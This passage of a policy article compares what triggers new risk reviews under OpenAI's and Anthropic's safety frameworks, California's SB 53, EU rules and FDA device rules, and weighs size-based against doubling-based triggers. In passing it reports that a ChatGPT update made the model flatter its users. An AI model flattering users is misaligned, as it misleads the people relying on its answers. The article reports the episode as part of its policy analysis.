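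An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide while a board committee oversees them. The framework doesn't require outside review before release. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, so a reassessment prompted by a rival's release could lead to weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's framework doesn't include a large rise in users among its examples of a changed deployment. It also tracks only severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI published this version nine days before it began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the framework did not require a test for flattery.

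Both companies' frameworks have some legal force in California. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. The law lets the companies decide most of what triggers a new assessment. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

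### Would growth alone trigger a review?

The table shows what triggers a new assessment under each law or framework. It leaves out NIST's guidance because it is voluntary.

| | Changed model | Greater capability | Elapsed time | Incident | More or different users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027) | Substantial modification | Only through a modification | No fixed interval | Serious incident | New purpose; some deployers must update their impact assessment |
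| EU code for general-purpose AI | Material change | Material change | Six months for the most capable models | Serious incident or near miss | Material change in use |
| EU Digital Services Act | New feature with critical impact | No | One year | Public crisis, if the Commission asks | 45 million monthly EU users |
| FDA device rules | Significant change outside an approved plan | No | None for most devices | Death, serious injury or some malfunctions | Major change in intended use |
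| Anthropic's policy | Only if riskier or more capable | Significantly more capable model | Three to six months | Next scheduled report | Next scheduled report |
| OpenAI's framework | New frontier model | Substantially more capable agent | Yearly review of the framework, under state law | Left to OpenAI's judgement | Significant change in deployment |

Suppose an AI assistant goes from 100,000 European users to ten million in a year, while the model, the features and the mix of users stay the same. The assistant would still be far below the Digital Services Act's user threshold, even if the law covers it. The FDA rules and the AI Act's rule on modifications wouldn't require anything, and OpenAI's framework probably wouldn't either. A review would take place under the EU code and Anthropic's policy because enough time had passed. If the assistant had 50 million users instead, the Digital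 Services Act could require an assessment because of growth alone.

Whether a scheduled review comes soon enough depends on how fast the deployment is growing. If the number of cases doubles every three months and reviewers start out busy a third of the time, they will have more work than they can handle in just under five months. A yearly review would come seven months too late, and a six-monthly one about five weeks too late. A rule requiring a review at every doubling would trigger one after three months, when the reviewers still had a third of their time free.

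The review also has to cover the right question. Anthropic's risk reports deal with catastrophic risks, so the policy gives the company no reason to examine in them whether ordinary users still read permission prompts. Anthropic investigated the prompts for other reasons, and more frequent risk reports would not have replaced that investigation.

### Size as a trigger

The best argument for triggers based on size is that they leave little room for debate. A company usually knows how many users it has, whereas METR and Anthropic could look at the same private data and still be unsure whether progress had sped up by a factor of two. A size threshold can also prompt a review before anyone gets hurt, and regulators can check whether a company has crossed it without understanding the model. The same reasoning supports the proposal to tie robotaxi permits to fleet size.

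Counting a service's users is easier than judging how dangerous it is, but even user counts can be disputed. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly EU users but argued in court that only about 30 million should count. It said the Digital Services Act applied only to the part of its site where outside sellers offer goods. An EU court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen those offers.

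A more serious objection is that size is a poor measure of risk. A service with 45 million users that seriously harms one in 10,000 of them harms 4,500 people. A companion app for lonely teenagers with a million users would harm 10,000 people if it harmed one in 100. The law would require a yearly risk assessment only from the larger service.

A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In early 2024, the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million monthly EU users, four million below the threshold. Telegram may simply have had 41 million users, but a company in that position can avoid the cost of yearly audits by choosing the counting method that gives the lowest defensible figure.

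Relative triggers, such as a review at every doubling, are harder to avoid because a company can escape them only by growing more slowly or misreporting its numbers. They also keep working after a company has passed the last fixed line. Their weakness is that they require many reviews of small services. A start-up that grows from 1,000 users to a million would need nine reviews, most of them while it had few users to harm. If a regulator started counting doublings at 100,000 users, that start-up would need three. The regulator could set a lower starting point for services aimed at children or patients.
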